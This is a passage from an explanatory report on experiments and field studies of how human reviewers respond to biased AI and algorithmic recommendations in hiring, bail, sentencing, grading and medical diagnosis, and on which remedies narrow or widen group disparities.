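With no advice or neutral advice, people showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rates. They measurably resisted only severe bias, and still followed it most of the time. By the earlier formula, with the choices made without AI as a, they copied severely biased advice in about 81% of decisions for high-paid jobs and 67% to 74% for low-paid ones. The comparable figure for the European professionals was around 10%.

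The widely quoted 90% is the share of people who chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate, not the share of interviews that went to White candidates. About 95% of the qualified White candidates got an interview, compared with about 55% of the non-White ones, a ratio of 0.58. Without AI, both rates were about 75%. The most unequal choice the rules allowed would have given a ratio of 0.50, because everyone had to invite at least one non-White candidate or the unqualified one. The format therefore limited how much the AI's bias could affect people's choices, and most of the effect that was possible occurred.

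Copying the AI's recommendation was also fairly reasonable. The candidates were about equally good and the participant had to leave one out, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker. Nothing in any single résumé showed that the advice was wrong. The bias was in the pattern of recommendations, and each person saw only one severely biased set. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people pass on an AI's bias when they have no particular reason to disagree with its advice. It provides little evidence about automation bias, in which people follow advice despite having such a reason. Because the candidates were about equal, there were also no errors to correct, so the experiment can't show whether a reviewer would choose a much better candidate whom the AI had ranked low.

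Participants who called the advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. Their choices barely moved when severe bias matched the common stereotype, with White candidates recommended for high-paid jobs and non-White candidates for low-paid ones, but shifted by about 49 percentage points when the bias ran the other way. They may have recognised the familiar bias and missed the unfamiliar one, but the researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with 260 participants and an AI that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Participants who noticed the bias relied less on the AI.

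The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having participants take an implicit association test either before or after screening the résumés. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. People who took it first were up to 13% more likely to favour candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. For high-paid jobs, they favoured Black and Hispanic candidates more often. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came mainly from participants favouring Asian candidates less often for low-paid jobs.

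The 13% result is tentative. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The effect also covered all the scenarios, including those without biased advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people more resistant to the AI. Test scores did not predict participants' choices. If the effect is real, simply thinking about race and status may have caused it, and nobody checked whether it lasted beyond the session.

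### Scores that affect groups differently

The participants in Wilson's experiment copied bias in both directions. A score can also increase a disparity if people respond to it differently depending on whom it describes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid online workers to predict whether real defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Some workers saw only a description of the defendant, and others also saw a risk score from a model trained on historical data.

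Workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both its accuracy and their own. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White defendants. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on these experiments and similar ones on lending, adds that people became more averse to risk when they saw a score. In a bail decision, that would tend to mean detaining more people.

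*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) tested a system that offers advice only when it is likely to help, and compared its results with an earlier study of pretrial scores. The earlier study had found that the scores' influence on predictions varied by race, and that participants deviated upwards from the scores for Black defendants and downwards for White defendants. The 2022 experiment reproduced the uneven influence but not the racial difference in how participants deviated from the scores.

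It also found that the algorithm on its own had a larger racial disparity in its classifications than any of the groups of people, with or without its advice, even though only the people had direct information about race. So even if people respond to a score unevenly, their decisions can still be fairer than those a court would make by applying the score automatically. This comparison doesn't show whether they are also fairer than the decisions people make without the score.

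### Following advice that fits a stereotype

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the best-known test of selective adherence, a set of three Dutch experiments, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction of teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, then made simulated decisions about the teachers' employment. Varying the source let the researchers check whether people trusted the same advice more when it came from an algorithm.

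In the first experiment, with 605 participants, they did not. The second, with 904, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, and equally so whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The problem was therefore not specific to AI, although an algorithm can produce far more predictions than an expert can.

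In the third experiment, the researchers found no selective adherence among 1,345 civil servants, who are much closer to the people who would review such advice at work. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters with the help of a discriminatory risk model. They suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal to test this. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments comes from ordinary citizens, and its absence among officials could reflect the scandal, their training or a real difference between officials and the public.

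Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers were more willing to follow an AI recommendation if it matched their own professional judgment. This preference need not involve a stereotype, and it is sometimes sensible, since agreement between two independent sources is a reason for confidence. But it makes review a weak check on errors that the officer and the AI share.

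### Bias that remains when the advice stops

In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute report three experiments in which participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task. Some participants had help from an AI that made a systematic error on one type of image. They made the same error more often than the others and kept making it after the researchers took the AI away, so removing a biased AI may not immediately undo its effect on people's judgment. The images had nothing to do with race or gender, so the experiments don't show whether people learn social prejudices from an AI the way they learned this mistaken rule.

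Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, published in late 2024, reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose sad about 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers chose sad about 65% of the time. New participants who interacted with this model became more likely to choose sad. Their judgements shifted more than those of participants who interacted with other people, partly because the model was more biased than the people whose answers it was trained on, and partly because participants gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI.

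Another of the experiments tested race and gender bias by showing participants images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion. The images mostly depicted White men, and after seeing them, participants were more likely to pick White men as the likely financial managers in a set of faces. Both research teams tested people soon after exposure, so it is unclear how long such effects last.

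Inherited bias would also distort a baseline measured after people have used the tool. Suppose the logistics company tests its recruiter without the tool after she has used it for a year. If she has learned the tool's preferences, her "unaided" decisions will reflect them, and the comparison will make the tool look harmless. The company would have to measure her decisions before it installs the tool, or use recruiters who have never worked with it.

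### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers can't tell from an overall rate of agreement whether reviewers copy, ignore or selectively use an AI's advice. Suppose an AI recommends a man in half of its decisions and a woman in the other half, and a reviewer working alone would also choose men and women equally often. If she copies half of the recommendations regardless of sex and decides the rest herself, she agrees with the AI 75% of the time and still chooses equal numbers of men and women. If she instead copies 80% of the recommendations for men but only 20% of those for women, and again decides the rest herself, she still agrees with the AI 75% of the time but chooses men in 65% of cases, a gap that neither she nor the AI would have produced alone.

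The results for the European professionals give little support to either side of the argument about human review. Because they ignored the advice, the professionals mostly avoided the discriminatory AI's influence, but they also lost most of the benefit the fair AI could have offered.

Several differences between the two main experiments could explain why one group copied the AI so much more than the other. Wilson's participants had four minutes to review five résumés, saw a simple recommendation for each candidate, and believed the study was about whether AI agrees with people and saves time. Gaudeul's participants saw short profiles with as many as seven separate grades, had just written down their own preferences, and knew whether their AI was fair or discriminatory. They were also professionals, while most of Wilson's participants had little or no hiring experience, though experience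 did not predict who followed the AI within Wilson's group. With so many differences, nobody can tell which mattered most. An experiment that varied only the time limit, or only whether participants knew the AI was discriminatory, would tell us more than another comparison between two studies.

Real recruiters differ from both groups in ways that could push the results in either direction. They see hundreds of recommendations from the same system, so they have more chance to notice a pattern and more time to get used to it. They may have to justify an override to a manager, or a rejection to a court. They can also find out more about an applicant. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same information about each applicant, which makes the comparison clean but excludes private information that a reviewer might add.

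## Experiments on ways to help reviewers

Researchers have tried several ways to give reviewers who copy biased advice better grounds for disagreeing with it. In the notation used earlier, a good remedy raises d, the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer reverses, without raising r, the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Most remedies tested so far either change little or move d and r in the same direction. Moving both can still narrow a disparity, but it adds errors elsewhere.

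### Explanations

In these experiments, an explanation shows the reviewer which features of a case pushed the AI towards its recommendation. A reviewer who can see that a rejection is based on the applicant's sex should know to override it.

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people recruited online. Each participant read 14 short biographies and decided, with help from an AI, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They earned a bonus of five pence per correct answer. The AI got six of the 14 wrong, all in line with stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

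The researchers trained two models that made identical recommendations for these biographies. One used only words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and pronouns. A third of the participants saw the job words highlighted, a third saw the gendered words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting.

Highlighting job words or gendered words did not make people more accurate. They got 59% right without highlighting, 57% with job words highlighted and 58% with gendered words highlighted. The AI alone would have scored 57%. But people who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI as less fair (2.5 out of 5, against 3.5 for those who saw job words) and overrode it more often. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* puts the increase at 4.5 percentage points. The extra overrides affected correct and incorrect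 recommendations about equally.

The disparity still shrank, from about 19 points to 9.7. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, but only 22% of the male ones. With the gendered words highlighted, they made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. The women benefit, since a recruiter looking for professors would now find more of them. Participants had simply become more suspicious whenever the AI called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one.

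Highlighting the job words widened the gaps. This is the more worrying result, because the advice was as biased as before but looked more respectable. If a vendor removes pronouns from a hiring tool, its explanations may reassure reviewers even though the recommendations haven't changed.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) found that even an explanation that exposes the bias can backfire. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took real loan records, added an invented gender or university to each, and trained a model on data in which women repaid less often. In every set of ten applicants, the model approved three of the five men and two of the five women, so the women's approval rate was 0.67 times the men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each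 feature counted for or against the applicant.

When the chart included gender, participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair, but they accepted fewer women than participants without a chart did. When the model used the applicant's university instead, with women's colleges as a proxy for gender, the chart again lowered women's acceptance rate but didn't help participants notice the unfairness. Some participants mistook the model's bias for a fact about the college, including one who wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college."

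After participants had seen ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had failed the 80% rule. They also told some of those who saw universities which colleges were associated with women. Without charts, disclosure did not significantly change the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates, as one would expect if people know that a bias exists but not which applicants it has harmed. With charts, disclosure raised women's acceptance rate, and in the university version it also improved the ratio. But people who had both charts and disclosure were no fairer than people who had neither, so the improvement only made up for the damage the charts had done.

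It is a little uncertain whether the disclosure caused the improvement. Every participant received the disclosure, after answering a survey question about whether the AI was fair to both genders. Comparing their decisions before and after can't separate the effect of the disclosure from the effects of that question or of practice.

It is unclear why seeing gender made Schoeffer's participants resist the AI and Goyal's participants go along with it. Perhaps a biography gives readers enough to form their own opinion, while a loan profile with a handful of features does not. In both experiments, though, people's opinion of the AI's fairness poorly predicted whether they could correct it.

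A third experiment seems to have a much better result. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between the shares of Black and White candidates denied parole fell from 27 percentage points to 19 with advice, and to 14 when the chart was added.

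Chance could produce the same numbers. The researchers calculated each participant's gap separately and ignored its direction, so random variation between participants could not cancel out. Someone who sees four Black and four White candidates and decides every case by coin toss will show a gap of 27 points on average, and this average shrinks as the number of candidates grows.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured gap (points) | Gap expected from coin tosses (points) |
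|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter significantly. The last two columns match closely, so the experiment is not good evidence that the charts reduced anyone's bias. The charts also contained random numbers, and the advice was right only half the time, so neither could have helped participants identify the candidates a biased AI had treated unfairly. Participants found the version with charts significantly harder to use.

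### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she has to commit to her own answer beforehand, she can compare the AI's advice with it. Researchers call this requirement "cognitive forcing".

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The others listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers made it correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

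Participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because every recommendation in the last block was wrong, accuracy there equals d. It was 52% among those who had judged first and 65% among those who had seen the AI's answer first, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. With 24 people in each group, the difference is less than two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

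Among the people who judged first, accuracy before they saw the advice did not decline significantly across the four blocks, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own diagnoses also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

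Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. In the last block, the researchers had paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue. This makes the failure to notice more striking, but it also makes the accuracy figures for that block harder to interpret, because the mismatch itself may have confused people.

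The experiment measured errors but did not compare groups of patients. Its most relevant finding for bias is that most reviewers missed a fall in accuracy from 90% to zero. Reviewers who miss a fall that large are unlikely to notice that a tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people in one group and 10% in another. Judging first also does not correct the reviewer's own bias. At Company B in the earlier example, where the recruiters were less fair than the tool, judging first could help preserve their preferences.

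Recording reviewers' first answers before the AI's advice appears might still be useful to the employer. These answers show what reviewers would have decided without that day's advice, and an auditor could compare them with the final decisions for each group. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect bias at scale, by monitoring results for different groups of patients. Green's proposal for institutional oversight includes similar tracking.

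### Telling reviewers where a recommendation came from

If people defer to a recommendation because it comes from an AI, hiding or changing the label could make them check it more carefully. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of the label in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a person and made either too harsh or too lenient. The news site Silicon Canals describes an example in which work worth an eight had received a five, and the teacher could see on the screen that four of its five parts were correct.

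The outcome was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's revised mark and the mark the work deserved. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that, for harsh marks, the gap was 22% larger when the mark was labelled as AI-generated. For lenient marks, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The grading fairness gap was 22% larger when teachers thought an AI had given the original mark, but a large relative difference can be a small one for the student. As an invented example, suppose teachers who thought a colleague had given the five raised it to seven on average, leaving a gap of one point. A gap 22% larger would be 1.22 points, so teachers who thought an AI had given the five would have raised it to about 6.8. The 22% does not mean that teachers missed 22% more errors or that marks were 22% too low. Despite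 its name, the gap is not between groups of students.

The result could still matter for disparities. If an AI marks one group too harshly and another too leniently, the label would lead teachers to leave more of the harsh errors in place, which would hurt only the first group. It is unclear whether the label has this effect outside grading. The Dutch experiments on selective adherence found that participants treated an algorithm's advice about teachers much like a human expert's, while Glickman and Sharot found that people gave more weight to answers they believed came from an AI.

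Hiding the source would be an odd remedy anyway, because reviewers who don't know that a score comes from an AI can't use what they know about its typical mistakes.

### Instructions and flags

An AI can recommend a decision to the reviewer, or it can describe something about the case and leave the decision to her. Hammaad Adam and colleagues compared the two in 2022, in a web experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Participants read about mental-health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw the AI's advice as a recommendation to call the police, and others saw only a flag for a risk of violence. The researchers could bias either version against African-American and Muslim men.

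Without AI advice, participants treated African-American and Muslim men the same as other men. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-clinicians sent the police to these men more often. When the AI gave equally biased advice as a flag, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. Adam, quoted in MIT's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, says the way advice is framed can have significant repercussions.

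This is probably the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because the experiment measured a disparity and the change costs almost nothing. It may also help explain why Wilson's participants, who saw outright recommendations, copied biased advice so much more than Gaudeul's professionals, who saw grades.

The likely drawback is the one Gaudeul's professionals faced, since people who give little weight to a biased AI also gain little from a fair one. Flags therefore seem to suit workplaces where staff are fairer than the tool, but not those where the employer bought the tool to correct its staff. A dispatcher on a night shift with more calls waiting might also start treating every flag as an instruction.

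### Effort, pay and attitudes

Reviewers may miss errors because correcting them is tedious or because nothing rewards the effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested both ideas with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

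Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They missed more errors than the other half did, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other half, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A company that requires a written reason for every override should probably expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken. If the tool's errors fall mainly on one group, that group loses most from the missed corrections.

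Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of workers had no effect on any measure. The bonus was small and most workers could not expect to win it, so a better scheme might do more. But workers may already have been doing their best. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Higher pay would not teach them those rules, or teach a recruiter how to interpret an unfamiliar foreign qualification.

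The researchers also tried making the first three figures all right or all wrong, to see whether first impressions would stick. They did not.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign scepticism, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. The task also favoured sceptics, because four in every seven figures were wrong. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily introduce more errors than it corrects, so sceptics may not always make the best reviewers.

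Reviewers can also intervene in the wrong cases. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 292 online participants had a prediction task and chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant. Some had to accept the advice unchanged, and others could adjust it. Participants who could adjust the advice chose the algorithm more often, by 7 percentage points. But participants were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendation was among its least accurate, and the option to adjust made decisions less accurate overall.

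This supports part of Green's argument, that the promise of oversight makes people more willing to adopt an algorithm even if the oversight doesn't work. It would also be bad for fairness if a tool's worst recommendations concerned the people it had least data on. Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on the setting, including the tool's reliability, the reviewer's expertise and whether she can examine the information behind a recommendation.

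### Which remedies researchers have tested on disparities

Only some of these experiments compared groups of people. The others measured accuracy or the size of the remaining error.

| Remedy or condition | Effect on a disparity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting gendered words | Narrowed it | None found |
| Highlighting job words | Widened it | None found |
| Charts of what drove a loan prediction | Widened it | Raised it |
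| Charts plus disclosure of the bias | No better than neither | No better than neither |
| Flags instead of instructions | Kept a biased AI from creating one | Not the main question |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Not tested | No improvement |
| An AI label on the recommendation | Not tested | Smaller corrections of harsh marks |
| Requiring a corrected value | Not tested | No clear change |
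| Bonus pay | Not tested | None found |
| Letting people adjust the advice | Not tested | Lowered it |

Two measures from the earlier experiments were also tested on group differences. Gillis and colleagues narrowed the average gender gap by showing people separate averages for men and women. In Wilson's study, the implicit association test may have shifted choices slightly.

A remedy can make reviewers more accurate without narrowing the gap between groups, so results on accuracy can't fill in the blanks in the middle column. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught 40% of the tool's errors in both groups left a gap of 6 points. If a remedy raised her catch rate to 60% in both groups, the gap would shrink to 4 points. If it raised the rate only in group A, perhaps because she knows those applicants' schools and employers better, the gap would grow to 8 points, even though she would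 be more accurate than before.

Researchers could find out which of these happens by reporting corrected errors and spoiled decisions separately for each group. Some designs would need little change. The Greek grading experiment, for instance, would need only a randomly assigned student name at the top of each piece of work.

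## Field evidence from courts, recruitment and admissions

Field studies capture pressures that are missing from experiments, where participants lose at most a small bonus for following bad advice. A judge who releases the wrong defendant, for example, may lose an election. But researchers in the field rarely control who sees which advice, and they often can't observe whether a decision was right.

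### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before the case ended. A points-based tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on each of these two risks. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

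It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released commit misconduct. If the tool would also have released 80, but ten of them are people the judge detained, nobody knows what those ten would have done.

Angelova and colleagues' solution relies on the court's rota, which made it close to random which judge a defendant got. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of cases, and the researchers could proceed as follows:

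1. Take everyone at or below some risk score, for instance the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. For each judge, calculate what share of this group she released and what share of those released committed misconduct.
2. Plot the judges' figures and extend the line through them to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the line doesn't have to extend far. Its endpoint estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the tool had released the whole group.
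3. Repeat this for other scores to get the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate. Then compare each judge with the tool at her own release rate.

Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does but releases more of them will match the tool's misconduct rate at her release rate, so the method doesn't count her overrides as errors.

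On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. They also estimate that 69% did worse than random selection would have, although this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). About 15.9% of released defendants committed misconduct, but only an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if the judges had released everybody. This implies that the jailed defendants were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those released, which is how judges could do worse than random selection.

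The tool was not especially sophisticated. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that pretrial tools typically score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's tool with a modern machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

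To measure racial disparity, the researchers estimated each judge's gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the tool. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to have smaller gaps, and this correlation is the basis for the widely quoted claim that the best 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges' gaps were smaller than the tool's, but they did not disappear.

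The tool is also an imperfect standard of fairness. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate that an algorithm trained on New York City data, without race as an input, would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A judge can therefore show a smaller racial gap than such a tool and still treat Black defendants worse than comparable white defendants.

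### What set the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify exactly who belongs to the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore labelled a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the tool, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group may thus include some judges who were slightly worse than the tool. Even so, that group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

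The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, so a court could not find its best reviewers by counting overrides. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't predict skill either, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Both groups also used the tool's inputs, such as prior arrests, in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone, which shows how the judges would have done if they had followed their own habits consistently. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the others did worse than theirs. Departing from habit because of something in the file therefore helped the first group and hurt the second.

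This is the private information that gave the best theoretical reason to expect a reviewer to add anything. Judges in this court got it mostly from a written report, because they usually decided before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were more lenient than their colleagues towards defendants whose files listed aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision.

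In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others reported giving more to demographics, mainly race. The survey is only suggestive because it covered so few judges, but it fits the earlier concern that a reviewer can mistake a stereotype for private information.

The study's most direct evidence that discretion can create a disparity comes from judges' reactions to shocking cases. After a judge handled the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The unrelated defendants were no riskier than before, and the tool's scoring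 had not changed. The drop came from the less skilled judges and brought no detectable reduction in misconduct.

### Recommendations as cover for judges

Angelova and colleagues interpret this reaction as a mental error, in which a vivid recent case distorts a judge's sense of risk. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, points out that a judge might instead assess the risk correctly but worry more about being blamed. Her own research examines how an algorithm's recommendation can change the consequences of a mistake.

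*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analyzes about 131,000 bail decisions made in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. A checklist rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and court staff could give judges the rating by phone. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation to release everyone rated low or moderate without payment, but left the checklist unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

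If recommendations only convey information, this one should have changed little, because the rating was already available. Albright's model allows for blame as well. A judge demands money bail if

P(detained) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct,

where the costs are damage to the judge's own reputation. The first probability assumes she demands money, and the second assumes she doesn't. To take invented numbers, suppose a defendant has a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge demands money, at a cost to her of 2, and a 15% chance of misconduct if she doesn't, at a cost of 10. The expected costs are 1 and 1.5, so she demands money. Now the legislature recommends release. If something goes wrong, she can say that she followed the recommendation, and the cost of misconduct falls from 10 to 6. The expected cost of leniency is now 0.9, so she releases him, although her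 estimate of his risk is still 15%.

Release without payment increased by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, a relative increase of about 50%. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, saw no similar increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional, so some of the effect may come from the rating itself. In the revised version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation had an effect of 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

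Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, according to the 2024 version, so the gap between them widened. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. This can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, another has 500 of each, and all of them have the same score. The first county's judge becomes 20 percentage points more likely to release anyone, and the second county's judge only 5. White defendants then gain 14.6 points on average and Black defendants 7.5, a disparity that an auditor would miss by checking each judge separately.

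Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political blame in more racially mixed places. In the example, if the penalty to the judge for a defendant's misconduct fell only from 10 to 8, the penalty for leniency would still be 1.2 and the judge would still require money bail. Her suggestion is conjecture, since she did not measure how much blame judges expected.

Human discretion created this gap, compared with using the tool alone. The recommendation depended only on the score, so if judges had always followed it, defendants with the same score would have received the same decision. But defendants with the same score may not be equally risky, and Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's New York estimates suggest that a score can itself disadvantage Black defendants. The racial finding also needs some caution because it does not appear in the abstract or introduction of the 2025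 version. It agrees, however, with Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same reform, which found that differences between places in how judges responded could widen racial gaps.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon returned to their usual decisions. There was little change in misconduct. This is some further evidence that fear of blame influences judges, since they would presumably have kept using the tool after the election if they had learned something from it.

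### Sentencing in Virginia and a randomised trial

Kentucky's large response seems unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the scores less over time, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). The reform did not produce the public safety gains its designers expected. Judges were also lenient towards young defendants with high scores, which might have helped Black defendants, who tend to be younger than white defendants in US criminal data. But Albright cites the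 study as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) ran the most cleanly designed of these court studies, a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on nine risk factors. Judges received the score in a randomly chosen set of cases, so differences between cases with and without it can't come from the choice of judge or defendant. Providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The result resembles that of the European professionals who mostly ignored their AI's grades.

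### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

The Danish recruitment study reaches the most favourable conclusion about human review. Kaya and Bogers compared the 58,765 Jobindex vacancies by whether the recruiter consulted the tool's list of 100 candidates or skipped it and searched by hand. Like the earlier ratio for licence holders, their conditional parity ratio is the rate at which recruiters contacted women in a pool, divided by the rate for men. In the main results, however, the ratio is less conditional than its name suggests, because the pool is everyone whose CV was online that month, whatever the job, so a nurse counts as part of the pool for an electrician's post.

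| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Tool alone, all 100 recommendations | 0.642 |
| Tool alone, top of the list | 0.699 |
| Contacted by manual search, list skipped | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the list after review | 0.791 |
| Contacted by manual search after review | 0.876 |
| All contacted when recruiters consulted the list | 0.854 |

The "top of the list" contains as many names as the recruiter eventually contacted for that vacancy, so it represents the result if the portal had automatically contacted the tool's highest-ranked candidates. The candidates reviewers chose from the list were considerably more balanced than that, but still slightly less balanced than those found by manual search alone. The combined group was more balanced than manual search alone only because of the manual searches that followed.

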